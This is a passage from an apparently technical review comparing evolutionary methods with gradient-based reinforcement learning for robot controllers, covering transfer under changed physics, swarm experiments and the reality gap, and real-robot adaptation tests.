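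| Change to Doom | AttentionAgent | World model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,125 | 959 |
| Higher walls | 934 | 243 |
| Different floor texture | 1,120 | 218 |
| Text on the screen | 1,035 | 240 |

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these alterations suit a controller with attention, because they leave the important objects unchanged. The controller failed under other alterations. When the researchers added a second road beside the real one, the car crossed over to it and drove there. When they replaced the grass with videos, the network selected patches from the video instead of the road, and the car stopped.

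Random noise in the background lowered the average score further, to −58. If the trials ran for the full 1,000 steps, the car reached only about 4% of the track. Training from scratch with the noise raised the score to 577, but the network still selected noisy patches and never the road. Keeping 20 patches instead of ten raised the score to 660. The selection step is therefore a weakness as well as a strength, because the controller gets no input from the road when other patches have higher totals.

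*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) replaces the square patches with image segments. The segment-based version scored 1,193 on the ordinary Doom task after 700 generations, significantly more than the patch-based version.

### Separating the design from the optimizer

Evolution also trained the controllers that failed in the experiments by Urzelai and Floreano, Najarro and Risi, and Leung and colleagues. Those failures count against the idea that evolution alone produces controllers that generalize well. They also suggest that plasticity helps, because the plastic and fixed networks were trained with the same kind of optimizer.

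Measuring the optimizer's contribution would require testing fixed and plastic networks, each trained both by evolution and by gradient descent. Najarro and Risi tested only the evolved ones. With the unfamiliar damage, the fixed network walked 68 units and the plastic network 452. A gradient-trained plastic network might have walked as far. Dittrich and colleagues' damage test compared evolved plastic networks with gradient-trained fixed ones, so it cannot separate the effect of the optimizer from that of plasticity.

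The racing results also suggest that design matters more than the optimizer. The genetic algorithm and PPO both trained networks that used the whole image, and over 100 trials each, the two networks' scores differed by less than two standard errors for every alteration to the game. AttentionAgent was also evolved, but new colours or black bars lowered its scores far less than they lowered those of the network evolved by the genetic algorithm.

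The genetic algorithm and world model baselines used the same network architecture. The evolved network did much better with black bars and the red blob, but worse with new colours. Evolution trained the whole network to score well in the game, whereas the world model's image-processing part learned to reconstruct pictures, including details that did not matter for driving. PPO also trained its whole network on the game's reward, but with backpropagation, and its results resemble the genetic algorithm's. The training goal is therefore a more likely explanation for the differences than the absence of backpropagation.

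Gradient-trained networks can also adapt during use, as OpenAI's robot hand did with its recurrent memory and the A1 did with its estimator. They can even have plastic weights. Najarro and Risi cite 2018 work by Miconi, Clune and Stanley, who used backpropagation to set how plastic each connection was. Their method did not give each connection its own kind of rule, whereas evolution did for the four-legged robot. But the Hebbian formula consists of sums and products, so it has a derivative with respect to each of its five numbers. Using those derivatives would be difficult in practice, because backpropagation would have to trace each number's effect through up to 1,000 weight updates in a trial.

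AttentionAgent's selection step is a bigger obstacle to gradient training. A tiny change in a patch's importance usually leaves the same ten patches selected, so the output does not change and the gradient is zero. When the change is large enough, one patch abruptly replaces another. Evolution uses only the final score, so it can train the network unmodified. Tang and colleagues describe gradient-trained alternatives, including soft attention and a selection step that needed separate training with random sampling. Evolution made the design simpler to train, but their experiments do not show that a gradient-trained controller with the same restricted view would be any less robust.

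## Comparisons in simulation under changed conditions

Researchers have compared evolution with reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks since the 1990s, when balancing a pole on a cart was a popular test. Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) write in *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* that evolutionary methods initially had a reputation for being more sample-efficient and scalable than classical reinforcement learning. That reputation predates PPO and today's larger networks, so it may not hold for current controllers.

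Three comparisons from 2022, 2025 and 2026 use modern algorithms. They provide more evidence about robots that can switch controllers or retrain after a change than about zero-shot transfer.

### Zero-shot transfer when the task changes

In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) trained controllers on sequences of 20 tasks, with no signal when the task changed. They compared an evolution strategy similar to OpenAI-ES and a genetic algorithm with PPO, three versions of PPO designed for changing tasks, and a population of PPO learners. For each task, all methods trained the same controller network for the same number of simulated time steps.

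| Task | Weights in the controller | Time steps per task | What changed in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 386 | 154 million | Pole length, from half to three times normal |
| Acrobot: swing up a two-link pendulum | 435 | 154 million | Mass of the links, by a factor of up to 1.15 |
| MountainCar: drive a weak car up a hill | 371 | 154 million | Gravity, by a factor of up to 1.5 |
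| HalfCheetah: run on two legs | 19,590 | 25 million | Floor friction, from 0.2 to 5 times normal |
| MiniGrid: find a goal in a room | 7,758 | 315 million | Size of the room |
| Kinetix: solve physics puzzles from images | 1.1 million | 13 million | The whole puzzle, including the robot's body |

In other runs, the program added a constant error to each sensor reading or reversed the commands, so the command for left pushed the cart right. Some settings alternated between two tasks, and others had ten tasks that each came up twice. Kinetix had 20 different puzzles.

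At each switch, the team measured the controller's score on the next task before training on it. The evolution strategy had the highest average in 10 of 14 settings, and in eight it was significantly better than every reinforcement learning method. The genetic algorithm did better than every reinforcement learning method in five. On HalfCheetah with sensor errors, the reinforcement learning methods had to relearn the task after every switch.

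These averages mix transfer to new tasks with memory of old ones. With two alternating tasks, only the first of the 19 switches leads to a new task, and the other 18 return to one the controller has already trained on. With ten tasks that each come up twice, ten of the 19 switches return to an earlier task. In Kinetix, every switch led to a new puzzle, and no method transferred to an unseen one. But a new puzzle can involve a different robot and require different behaviour, which is a much larger change than a slippery floor.

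Another problem with the zero-shot average is that, when commands are reversed, a controller can score high because it fails to adapt. Suppose success scores 100 and failure scores 0. A controller that learns one order of commands and never adapts will fail at one switch and succeed at the next, so it averages about 50. A controller that fully relearns the task each time has the wrong order at every switch and averages 0. On Acrobot and MountainCar, the evolution strategy learned only one order. The genetic algorithm learned both, and at each switch it scored no better than an untrained network.

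Nisioti and colleagues link the evolution strategy's results to its tolerance of weight changes. In their comparison, the methods that best combined learning and memory were also those whose controllers, when slightly altered, often solved both the current and the next task. This link is plausible, but it concerns controllers already trained on a series of tasks. In Tang and colleagues' racing game, where all training came before the change, a genetic algorithm and PPO performed about equally well.

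### Choosing among stored controllers

In *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022) tested robots that could pick a new controller after conditions changed. They compared four quality-diversity methods with four reinforcement learning methods that are also designed to produce varied behaviour.

Their reinforcement learning methods train a single network that receives a skill number along with the robot's state. There are five numbers, and the network should behave differently for each. In DIAYN, a second network guesses the skill number $z$ from the robot's state $s$, and the controller receives the bonus

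$$\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the second network gives to the correct number and $p$ is the probability of guessing it by chance, here 0.2. If $q$ is 0.9, the bonus is about 1.5. If $q$ is 0.2, the bonus is zero, because the skill looks like any other. DADS instead rewards skills that have distinct and predictable effects on the robot's movement. Chalumeau and colleagues either added these bonuses to the task reward at every step or used SMERL, which gives the bonus only in trials that score within 10% of a good controller.

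The quality-diversity methods stored up to 1,024 separate controllers. MAP-Elites and AURORA changed the weights at random, and AURORA also learned to sort the behaviours. PGA-MAP-Elites and PGA-AURORA used a policy gradient for half of the changes, so they are hybrids of evolution and gradient training.

Each method trained for two hours on one graphics processor, with five runs per robot. The table gives the median of the best score in each run before any change.

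| Method | Uses policy gradients | Simulated steps in two hours | Ant (four legs) | Walker (two legs) | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMERL with DIAYN | Yes | 10 million | 1,710 | 1,190 | 1,890 |
| SMERL with DADS | Yes | 8.5 million | 1,610 | 1,170 | 1,920 |
| DIAYN plus task reward | Yes | 10 million | 1,340 | 1,000 | 2,130 |
| DADS plus task reward | Yes | 8.5 million | 1,240 | 630 | 1,890 |
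| PGA-MAP-Elites | Partly | 180 million | 1,450 | 1,220 | 1,750 |
| PGA-AURORA | Partly | 110 million | 1,440 | 1,050 | 1,470 |
| MAP-Elites | No | 1,600 million | 425 | 687 | 1,230 |
| AURORA | No | 1,200 million | 505 | 571 | 1,210 |

The team then changed gravity or the strength of the motors in one leg, using 20 values for each. They ran every learned skill 100 times in the changed simulator and kept the one with the highest median score.

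When the changes were below 50%, the two hybrids performed about as well as the reinforcement learning methods, while MAP-Elites and AURORA did worse on all three robots. Under larger changes, quality-diversity methods generally did better than reinforcement learning. With gravity divided by four, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40% of its score, while the reinforcement learning methods lost at least 60%. A quality-diversity method also came first in 10 of the 12 most extreme cases (the two ends of both ranges on each robot).

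On Ant, MAP-Elites lost at most 20% of its score across the whole range of gravity, while most methods lost at least 70% at the extremes. But MAP-Elites started with only 425 points, so a 20% loss would leave it with 340, while a controller that started at 1,710 and lost 70% would still have 513.

The four reinforcement learning methods also differed in how they handled a change. When the motors in one of Ant's legs changed by less than 25%, SMERL with DIAYN outperformed DIAYN plus task reward by more than 20%. DIAYN plus task reward did better once the motors had lost more than 60% of their strength. SMERL prioritizes good scores over variety, so this looks like the same trade-off that separates the reinforcement learning methods from quality-diversity, except that gradient training produced both sets of skills here. This suggests that variety matters for large changes whichever optimizer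 produces it.

Quality-diversity also benefited from having more alternatives to choose from. If skills had independent, normally distributed scores in the new conditions, the best of five would be 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of 1,000 would be 3.2 above it. Chalumeau and colleagues gave the reinforcement learning methods only five skills because DIAYN and related methods often fail to learn larger numbers of distinct skills. This is a limitation of those methods, but an engineer could still train many separate networks with gradient methods and store them.

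This procedure also needs up to 102,400 trials for a full repertoire, compared with 500 for five skills. At five seconds per trial, 102,400 trials would take a real robot almost six days. Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot needed about eight trials because a statistical model chose which gaits to test. The 2022 results therefore show what the repertoires contained but don't measure how quickly a damaged robot would find it.

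### Retraining in stages

If none of the stored controllers works, the optimizer has to run again. Nisioti and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods build on what they have already learned. They ran each method ten times on a series of increasingly difficult tasks.

One series used logic circuits instead of robots. In the parity task, a network has to output 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1. The network starts with two bits and gets another whenever it answers every combination correctly. CMA-ES and NEAT solved every level, but PPO never got past the first. PPO solved the task perfectly when the team trained it directly on six bits, so the changes between levels caused its difficulty, rather than parity itself.

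In another series, the network had to learn new logic operations without losing the old ones. CMA-ES completed all nine levels, NEAT stopped at the fifth and PPO at the first. The evolved networks had a feedback advantage because each candidate's score covered every possible input, while PPO saw one randomly chosen input per episode.

The robot tests had a similar outcome. A simple rolling robot had to pass seven invisible markers in order to get through a maze. On average, NEAT reached about five markers, and CMA-ES and HyperNEAT (which evolves a network that generates the controller's weights) reached about three. PPO got stuck at the first, even when its input included the location of the next marker. MAP-Elites stored controllers that reached every part of the maze but did not pass the markers in the required sequence, so its varied repertoire did not help here.

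When the four-legged Ant replaced the rolling robot, NEAT lost its advantage and it too reached only the first marker. NEAT scored highest on HalfCheetah, which had to run over obstacles of increasing height. PPO ran faster but often flipped over. When all the obstacles had the maximum height from the start, PPO got stuck at the first one, while NEAT got past them, mostly by flipping over.

These tests varied the task but not friction, gravity or mass. They show that PPO can have trouble learning in stages, and that some evolutionary methods handle this better on simple bodies. Nisioti and colleagues say that reinforcement learning methods designed for transfer might do well on the same tasks.

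### Retraining after the physics changes

The 2026 study addressed both gaps by changing the physics and including versions of PPO designed to keep learning. Ordinary PPO can lose plasticity, meaning that after many tasks its network learns a new task less well than a fresh network would. ReDo-PPO resets inactive neurons, TRAC-PPO pulls the weights back towards their starting values, and C-CHAIN limits how much an update for some states changes the controller's behaviour in others.

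Nisioti and colleagues measured how well a method performed on each task at the end of training on it, and how much of that performance it later lost (forgetting). Their overall measure subtracts forgetting from the learning score. A method that learns to 0.9 and loses 0.5 gets 0.4, while one that learns to 0.7 and loses 0.1 gets 0.6. The second method would suit a robot that keeps moving between dry and wet floors, while the first would suit a robot with permanent damage.

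The genetic algorithm learned new tasks best in ten of 18 settings. The evolution strategy had the best balance of learning and forgetting in eight of the 18, and in those eight it significantly outperformed every reinforcement learning method. No reinforcement learning method had a comparable lead over the evolutionary methods in any setting. The modified versions of PPO usually learned more than ordinary PPO in settings where ordinary PPO had lost plasticity, but each forgot more than ordinary PPO in over half of the settings.

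The two evolutionary methods adapted differently because they search differently. When MountainCar's commands reverse, almost every slightly changed copy of the old controller fails with the same score. In an evolution strategy, equal scores within each mirrored pair cancel, so the search has no direction to move in. The genetic algorithm made mutations five times as large on this task and needed only one mutated controller to work. It then built on that controller, but lost the solution to the earlier task.

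Greater variety in the population helped further. In DeepSea, a grid game that gives a reward only after 12 correct moves in a row, the team kept changing which command moved the player right. A genetic algorithm found the new solution after 11% of these changes, compared with 57% for a version that also favoured unusual behaviour. This improvement applies to the best member of the population, since averaging the weights of very different controllers usually produces one that does not work.

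HalfCheetah was an exception to the evolutionary methods' success, as the reinforcement learning methods scored higher both with and without task changes. Their lead therefore did not come from better adaptation. Nisioti and colleagues think the best running gaits need finely tuned weights, which an evolution strategy's averaging smooths over. Network size alone did not prevent evolution from working, since on Kinetix both evolutionary methods trained networks of 1.1 million weights to higher scores than reinforcement learning did with the same number of steps.

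### Evolving the reward and training the controller by gradient

Evolution can also improve a gradient-trained controller indirectly. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) used CMA-ES to adjust the reward from which PPO learns. They wanted to use test environments that return only a total score, which is enough for CMA-ES but not for PPO. An environment might return only a score because its owner keeps the details private.

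Their method adds a weighted sum of the robot's state and command to the original reward:

$$\hat r_\nu(s,a)=r(s,a)+\nu^{\top}\phi(s,a)$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ lists the scaled state and command values, and $\nu$ contains the weights that CMA-ES chooses. A negative weight on a joint's speed, for instance, discourages fast movement of that joint in one direction. The method works as follows:

1. Train a controller with PPO and the original reward in one simulator with normal physics.
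2. Let CMA-ES propose 60 different sets of reward weights.
3. For each set, train a copy of the controller for another 81,920 steps, still with normal physics.
4. Test each copy in 25 simulators with altered physics and record its average score under the original reward.
5. Give the scores to CMA-ES, keep the best controller as the next starting point, and return to step 2, for up to 100 rounds.

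The altered simulators varied both mass and gravity for the pendulum, and both mass and floor friction for the other robots, each between 0.1 and 3 times its normal value. The table gives average scores in 100 new simulators from the same range, with five runs per method. The randomized PPO controllers trained directly on the normal simulator and the 25 altered ones.

| Robot | PPO, normal physics only | PPO, 26 simulators | PPO with evolved reward |
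|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with five runs per method, none could have been. The smallest possible two-sided p-value was 2/252, or about 0.0079, and the corrected threshold was 0.00625. On the pendulum and Hopper, every run with an evolved reward beat every ordinary PPO run, which gives that minimum p-value. The evidence of improvement on these two robots is therefore stronger than "not significant" suggests.

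The cause of the improvement is less clear. Each round also used altered physics to pick the best of 60 controllers, which could have helped even if the reward had stayed the same. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. The full search could use about 490 million training steps after the initial 30 million, compared with 50 million for the randomized version. That version also used only 26 fixed simulators, far less variety than domain randomization usually provides.

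The team then extended the range to 4.5 times the normal values. The controllers usually still performed well when one property exceeded three times its normal value, the limit in the simulators used to select them, but performance fell sharply when both did. Good performance under each change separately is therefore not enough to predict performance under both.

### What a fair comparison requires

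Which method looks better can depend on whether the training budget is measured in time or in simulated steps. Chalumeau and colleagues gave every method equal time, in which MAP-Elites ran about 160 times as many simulated steps as DIAYN plus task reward. They argue that only time matters when training happens in a simulator. That is reasonable for an engineer with a fast simulator and a graphics processor, but for any further training on a real robot, the number of steps the robot takes matters too.

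Training can also differ when both methods get the same number of steps. On CartPole, the 2026 study's budget gave the evolution strategy 200 updates per task and PPO 480,000 small gradient steps. On most of the simple tasks, PPO could reach its final score in a fraction of this budget, and the remaining training may have made it too specialized. A population of eight PPO learners, each making an eighth of the updates, coped better with changes on Acrobot and MountainCar. But when the team changed PPO's batch size to vary the number of gradient steps 32-fold, PPO's balance of learning and forgetting hardly changed in seven of nine settings. Excess training is therefore unlikely to explain all of PPO's difficulties.

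A fair comparison also requires comparable networks. The 2022 and 2026 studies used the same controller layers for all methods, whereas NEAT in the 2025 study could grow its own network. This may explain part of NEAT's lead over PPO in the maze. The parity result does not depend on growing the network, because CMA-ES changed only the weights and still solved every level.

Settings that suit one method can make another fail, so each needs its own tuning. In the 2026 study, the evolution strategy usually learned nothing when its random weight changes were less than a third of the chosen size, and it failed everywhere when they were ten times that size. The genetic algorithm learned across almost the whole range. The 2025 study tuned PPO separately for logic and robot tasks but used default settings for CMA-ES, so extra tuning does not explain CMA-ES's success on the circuits.

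Experimenters must also choose which controller from an evolved population to test. In 2026, Nisioti and colleagues tested the average of the population's weights, because picking the best of many noisy scores would have overstated the performance of the evolutionary methods. The average suits an evolution strategy, which already maintains one, but it can underrate a genetic algorithm, whose best member may work when the average does not. Choosing the best member in one set of trials and measuring it in another would avoid both problems.

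The reward is harder to equalize, because using the same one for both methods can favour one of them. It is better to train each method with a reward that works for it and then score all the finished controllers on the same task measure, as Usaratniwart and colleagues did for their versions of PPO. Doing this with evolved and gradient-trained controllers would show how well each method can do, although the comparison would then test the choice of reward as well as the method.

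## Comparisons and transfer tests on real robots

Tests on real robots give more direct evidence about transfer than simulated comparisons do, because a real robot differs from its simulator in many ways at once, including some that nobody has measured. In simulated comparisons, experimenters choose what changes after training and usually change only one or two properties. But tests on real robots take much longer, and very few include both evolved and gradient-trained controllers.

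### Nine evolutionary methods on a robot swarm

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) ran an unusually thorough test of evolved controllers in swarm robotics, where many simple robots work together without a leader. Their paper, *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, compares nine evolutionary methods on five missions, first in simulation and then with 20 real robots.

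The robots were e-pucks, which have two wheels and are 7 cm wide. Each robot ran its own copy of the same network. The network had 25 inputs: eight proximity readings, eight light readings, three readings of the floor's colour, five numbers about nearby robots and a constant. Its two outputs set the wheel speeds.

CMA-ES and xNES each evolved networks with and without a hidden layer, and NEAT ran in four versions. The ninth method, EvoStick, is a basic evolutionary algorithm with a population of 100. In each generation it keeps the best 20 networks unchanged and fills the other 80 places with mutated copies of them.

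| Mission | What the robots had to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Gather on one of two black areas | Robots on the fuller area, added up over 180 seconds |
| Homing | Gather on a single black area | Robots on it after 120 seconds |
| Foraging | Travel between black "food" areas and a white nest | Round trips in 180 seconds |
| Shelter | Gather in a space with walls on three sides | Robots inside, added up over 180 seconds |
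| Directional gate | Drive through a gate from north to south | Correct passes minus wrong ones in 120 seconds |

The nine methods each ran ten times on each mission, with 200,000 simulated trials per run, and produced 450 networks in total. The simulator added noise to the sensors and wheels and varied the starting conditions. The team then ran the networks on the real swarm without changing them.

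The first of the two baselines, Chocolate, builds a controller from parts that people wrote in advance. It has six behaviours, such as exploring, heading for the light and moving towards neighbours, and six conditions for switching between them, such as a black floor. A search algorithm chooses up to four behaviours, connects them and tunes their settings, using the same simulator and the same number of trials as the evolutionary methods. The second baseline was a random walk, in which robots drove straight until they met an obstacle, then turned for a random time.

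In simulation, all nine evolutionary methods significantly outperformed the random walk and did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the real robots, they all lost much of their performance, and the differences among them disappeared. They were significantly worse than Chocolate, whose performance fell by much less, and only marginally better than the random walk.

The more sophisticated algorithms were therefore no better in practice than EvoStick. Hasselmann and colleagues did not test any gradient-trained controllers, so their study does not show how evolution compares with gradient training. PPO might have failed just as badly with the same networks and simulator.

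### Overfitting and stuck robots

Hasselmann and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting. A neural network can produce a very wide range of behaviours, including many that work only because of the simulator's errors, and evolution finds some of them. Chocolate can produce far fewer behaviours, so it cannot fit the simulator as closely. In statistical terms, it has more bias but less variance.

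They also argue that the simulator was reasonably accurate, because the random walk performed about the same in simulation and reality. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random walk needs only the wheels and obstacle detection, so errors in the light, floor or neighbour sensors would not affect it. Chocolate's behaviours and conditions also use those sensors, so its satisfactory results on the real robots are better evidence that the simulator was accurate enough for these missions.

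The robots' paths show two physical problems. Simulated robots slid along walls and past each other, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters, mostly against the walls. The simulated robots were also identical, so they could circle the arena in an orderly way, but real e-pucks have slightly different sensors and motors, and some followed squashed, irregular paths. Both problems got worse where robots crowded together.

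These observations are compatible with overfitting, which requires some difference between simulator and reality that a controller can exploit. For example, a strategy that sends many robots along a wall could score well in the simulator but fail as soon as one real robot got stuck.

Chocolate's smaller set of behaviours may not fully explain why it did better. The networks without a hidden layer had 50 weights and those with one had about 350, yet they performed similarly on the real robots, so reducing the number of weights did not solve the problem. People also wrote Chocolate's behaviours for this kind of robot, so the search did not have to discover how to avoid an obstacle or approach a light. That built-in knowledge may have mattered as much as the smaller set of behaviours.

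One way to separate the two is to keep Chocolate's structure but evolve its parts, as the Arlequin method does with behaviours evolved by EvoStick. The 2022 study described below includes controllers from Arlequin but groups them with those from Chocolate and similar methods, so its results can't be used to separate the two.

Hasselmann and colleagues recommend regularization, which covers techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Early stopping, for example, ends the search before the network has fully adapted to the simulator. Earlier experiments had suggested that early stopping could help evolved swarms, but no reliable method existed yet.

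### A second simulator in place of reality

People often attribute the reality gap to the real world being more complex than any simulator. In *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, Ligot and Birattari (2018) tested whether performance can drop without this added complexity. They designed controllers in one simulator and tested them in another, which they called a pseudo-reality.

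Ligot and Birattari wanted to reproduce a result from an earlier swarm experiment. EvoStick had outperformed Vanilla, a predecessor of Chocolate with the same prepared parts, in simulation, but Vanilla had outperformed EvoStick on real robots. They adjusted the noise in their second simulator by trial and error until Vanilla also outperformed EvoStick there. The table gives the settings and a range from which they later drew many pseudo-realities at random.

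| Noise setting | Design simulator | Pseudo-reality | Range for random pseudo-realities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Proximity sensors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Light sensors | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 to 1.50 |
| Floor sensors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Chance of failing to locate a neighbour | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

Light readings run from 0 to 1, so an error of up to 0.90 in either direction hides most of the signal. The two simulators differed only in noise. That difference was enough to cause a large drop and reverse the ranking, so neither effect requires a more complex world.

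However, the pseudo-reality was noisier, so controllers might have done worse in it because the missions were harder. Ligot and Birattari (2020) addressed this in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* by using each simulator for both design and testing. They report that performance can drop even when the test simulator cannot be the more complex one. They also found drops across the randomly drawn pseudo-realities, but that result is less informative about difficulty because about 97% of the range for light noise lies above the design value of 0.05.

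In his doctoral thesis, Ligot (2023) concludes that the reality gap is a generalization problem like the one in machine learning. The pseudo-reality experiments support this by showing that a difference in noise can be enough to cause a gap, but they do not show that friction and other physical errors are unimportant.

The design simulator's settings also help explain why the usual precautions failed in the 2021 study. New random errors affected the sensors and wheels at every step, but the strength of the noise was the same in every trial. A controller could therefore depend on the noise, as the light seeker from 1995 did. Jakobi's successful transfers used much wider variation between trials. Ligot and Birattari's random pseudo-realities would have provided some of that variation during evolution, but the two researchers used them only to test finished controllers.

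### Predicting performance without building the swarm

In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) tested whether a pseudo-reality could predict which controllers will work on real robots. They used 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, whose real performance was already known. Evolution had produced about half of them, modular methods such as Chocolate had produced most of the others, and human designers had made the rest.

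They measured the error of each prediction as

$$\left(\frac{\text{predicted score}-\text{real score}}{\text{real score}}\right)^2$$

The median error was 1.0 for the design simulator and 0.26 for the pseudo-reality. For evolved networks alone, the design simulator's median error was almost 26. Since $\sqrt{26}\approx 5.1$, the typical prediction exceeded the real score by about five times that score, making it about six times as large. For modular methods, the error was 0.1, so the typical prediction was off by about 30% of the real score.

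The improvement for evolved networks is less impressive than it looks, because this measure penalizes pessimistic predictions only lightly. Predicting zero for every controller would always give an error of 1. The pseudo-reality's median error for evolved networks was also 1, no better than if it had predicted that they would all fail completely.

Rankings avoid this problem. Ligot and Birattari took each pair of controllers from the same study and checked whether the simulator correctly predicted which would do better on the real robots.

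| Simulator used for the prediction | All pairs | Same kind of design method | Different kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design simulator | 47% | 45% | 51% |
| Fixed pseudo-reality | 54% | 46% | 67% |
| One random pseudo-reality | 51% | 45% | 60% |

The fixed pseudo-reality was useful for deciding between, for example, an evolved network and a modular controller, but it could not pick the better of two evolved networks. Taking the median score from 30 or 50 random pseudo-realities gave more accurate predictions than using one, though the proportion of pairs ranked correctly rose only to about 53%.

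Ligot and Birattari tested whether the pseudo-reality, which had predicted real scores better than the design simulator, was also better for designing controllers. They used EvoStick and Chocolate on aggregation and foraging, made ten controllers for each combination of method, mission and simulator, and ran all 80 on the real swarm. The table shows the average loss as a share of the score in the simulator used for design.

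| Method | Designed in the original simulator | Designed in the pseudo-reality |
|---|---|---|
| EvoStick | 81% | 86% |
| Chocolate | 29% | 25% |

The choice of simulator made little difference to either method. EvoStick fitted whichever simulator it used. Losses as unequal as 81% for EvoStick and 29% for Chocolate can easily reverse a ranking. For example, if their controllers scored 100 and 80 in simulation, those scores would become 19 and 57 on the real robots.

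In an earlier comparison, Francesca and colleagues found that swarms designed by human experts also performed worse on real robots than in simulation. Like an optimization algorithm, a person who tests a program in a simulator and keeps whatever works is selecting for performance in that simulator. Both the experts and the algorithms benefited from having fewer behaviours to choose from.

### Moving a controller to another robot

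A controller may also have to move from one real robot to another. Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, using two kinds of ground robot with equivalent sensors and abilities. The researchers could either copy the finished controller to the new robot or run the design method again for that robot.

Some controllers seemed able to transfer directly, but newly designed ones performed better. An engineer with a simulator of the new robot therefore has good reason to repeat the design process. However, this is retraining, so its results provide little evidence about how robust the original controllers were.

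### Evolution and policy gradients on a four-legged robot

Song, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning*, tested both kinds of training on the same real robot, a Minitaur with four legs and eight motors. They trained controllers in simulation, changed the real robot and gave each controller 50 short trials to adapt.

Their training method was meta-learning, which looks for weights that a short adaptation procedure can quickly improve. The goal is

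$$\theta_{\text{meta}}=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[f^{T}\big(U(\theta,T)\big)\Big]$$

where T is a simulator with randomly drawn physics, U is the adaptation procedure and $f^T$ is the expected return in that simulator. The formula scores the controller after adaptation, so a controller that walks poorly at first can still be a good starting point.

The gradient-based version was Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which adapts the controller with a few policy gradient steps. The evolutionary version used an evolution strategy to find the starting weights. On the robot, it then adapted them as follows:

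1. Make ten copies of the current controller and add random noise to the weights of each.
2. Run every copy on the robot for three seconds.
3. Keep the one with the highest return, or the current controller if none of the copies beats it.
4. Repeat until there have been five rounds.

Song and colleagues' procedure takes 50 trials and 150 seconds of walking. They chose it because trials on a legged robot are very noisy. The same controller can walk well in one trial and fall in the next because a foot landed slightly differently. If two of the ten copies fall, the procedure picks from the other eight. A policy gradient estimate includes the falls, which can push the weights in the wrong direction when there are so few trials.

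The procedure keeps the highest of several noisy scores, so it tends to favour lucky copies, as in the optimizer's curse. Song and colleagues proved that it can tolerate a limited number of extremely low scores, but only if errors that raise scores are bounded. In practice, an accident is more likely to make a robot fall than to make it walk twice as far.

In simulation, the team varied the robot's mass, motor strength, battery voltage, friction and delay. They then tested it under two real changes:

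- Less power and an uneven load. They reduced the supply from 16.8 to 10 volts, far below the 14.8-volt minimum in training, and attached 500 g to the robot's right side. Training had never moved the centre of mass in this way.
- Slippery feet. They replaced the rubber feet with tennis balls.

With less power and the extra load, the robot first veered to the right. After the evolutionary procedure adapted the controller, the robot walked straighter and its return doubled. With slippery feet, it also walked significantly further than before.

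The gradient-based controller started at about the same level as the evolved one in both tests. It also had 50 trials, split into two gradient steps of 25 each. Its performance did not improve under the first change and got worse with slippery feet.

This is good evidence that the evolutionary procedure adapted the robot better from a small number of noisy trials. It isn't evidence that evolution makes a controller more robust before adaptation, since the two controllers performed about equally well at the start. The advantage may also come from the procedure used on the robot rather than the training before it. An engineer could apply the same search to gradient-trained weights, but the study reports no such test.

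The team also reports no real-robot results for a gradient-trained controller that performed better than gradient-based MAML in simulation, both before and after adaptation. They trained that controller with policy gradients and domain randomization. The controller they tested on the Minitaur with plain domain randomization was trained with an evolution strategy, and it performed about as well as the evolved meta-learning controller did before adaptation.

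The two methods may also have benefited from different networks. Song and colleagues note that evolution can adapt simple linear controllers, while gradient-based meta-learning relies on more flexible ones. They tuned the gradient-based method's settings with a grid search, so lack of tuning is a less likely explanation for its failure.

Their simulated tests also showed overfitting to trial length. Training trials lasted 500 time steps, and in longer trials some robots fell soon after step 500. With 50 trials, the evolutionary procedure could correct this too.

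Gradient-trained robots have since adapted much faster without scored trials. A year later, Kumar and colleagues' A1 robot adjusted to heavy loads and slippery floors using only its last half second of movement. Song and colleagues' robot, by contrast, needed motion capture to measure its return, which would be impractical outdoors. MAML's failure therefore does not show that gradient-trained controllers are generally bad at adapting.

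### Particle swarms and reinforcement learning

In *A Comparison of PSO and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Obstacle Avoidance*, Di Mario, Talebpour and Martinoli (2013) trained simulated Khepera III robots to drive quickly around a square arena without hitting anything. The Khepera III is a real robot, but they ran the comparison only in simulation. The only data from real hardware were proximity sensor measurements, which they used to calibrate the simulated readings.

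Particle swarm optimization (PSO) is a population-based search closely related to evolution. Each "particle" is a complete set of weights that moves towards the best weights it has found and the best that neighbouring particles have found. Here, PSO used 20 particles to search for the 20 weights of a simple linear controller.

Q-learning, the method compared with PSO, estimates how much reward each action will bring in a given situation. One version stored these estimates in a table, and the other used a neural network trained by backpropagation. Only the second counts as gradient training in the sense used here. Because Q-learning had to choose from a fixed set of wheel speeds, Di Mario and colleagues also ran PSO with a fixed set of speeds, and with sensors that detected only whether an obstacle was near.

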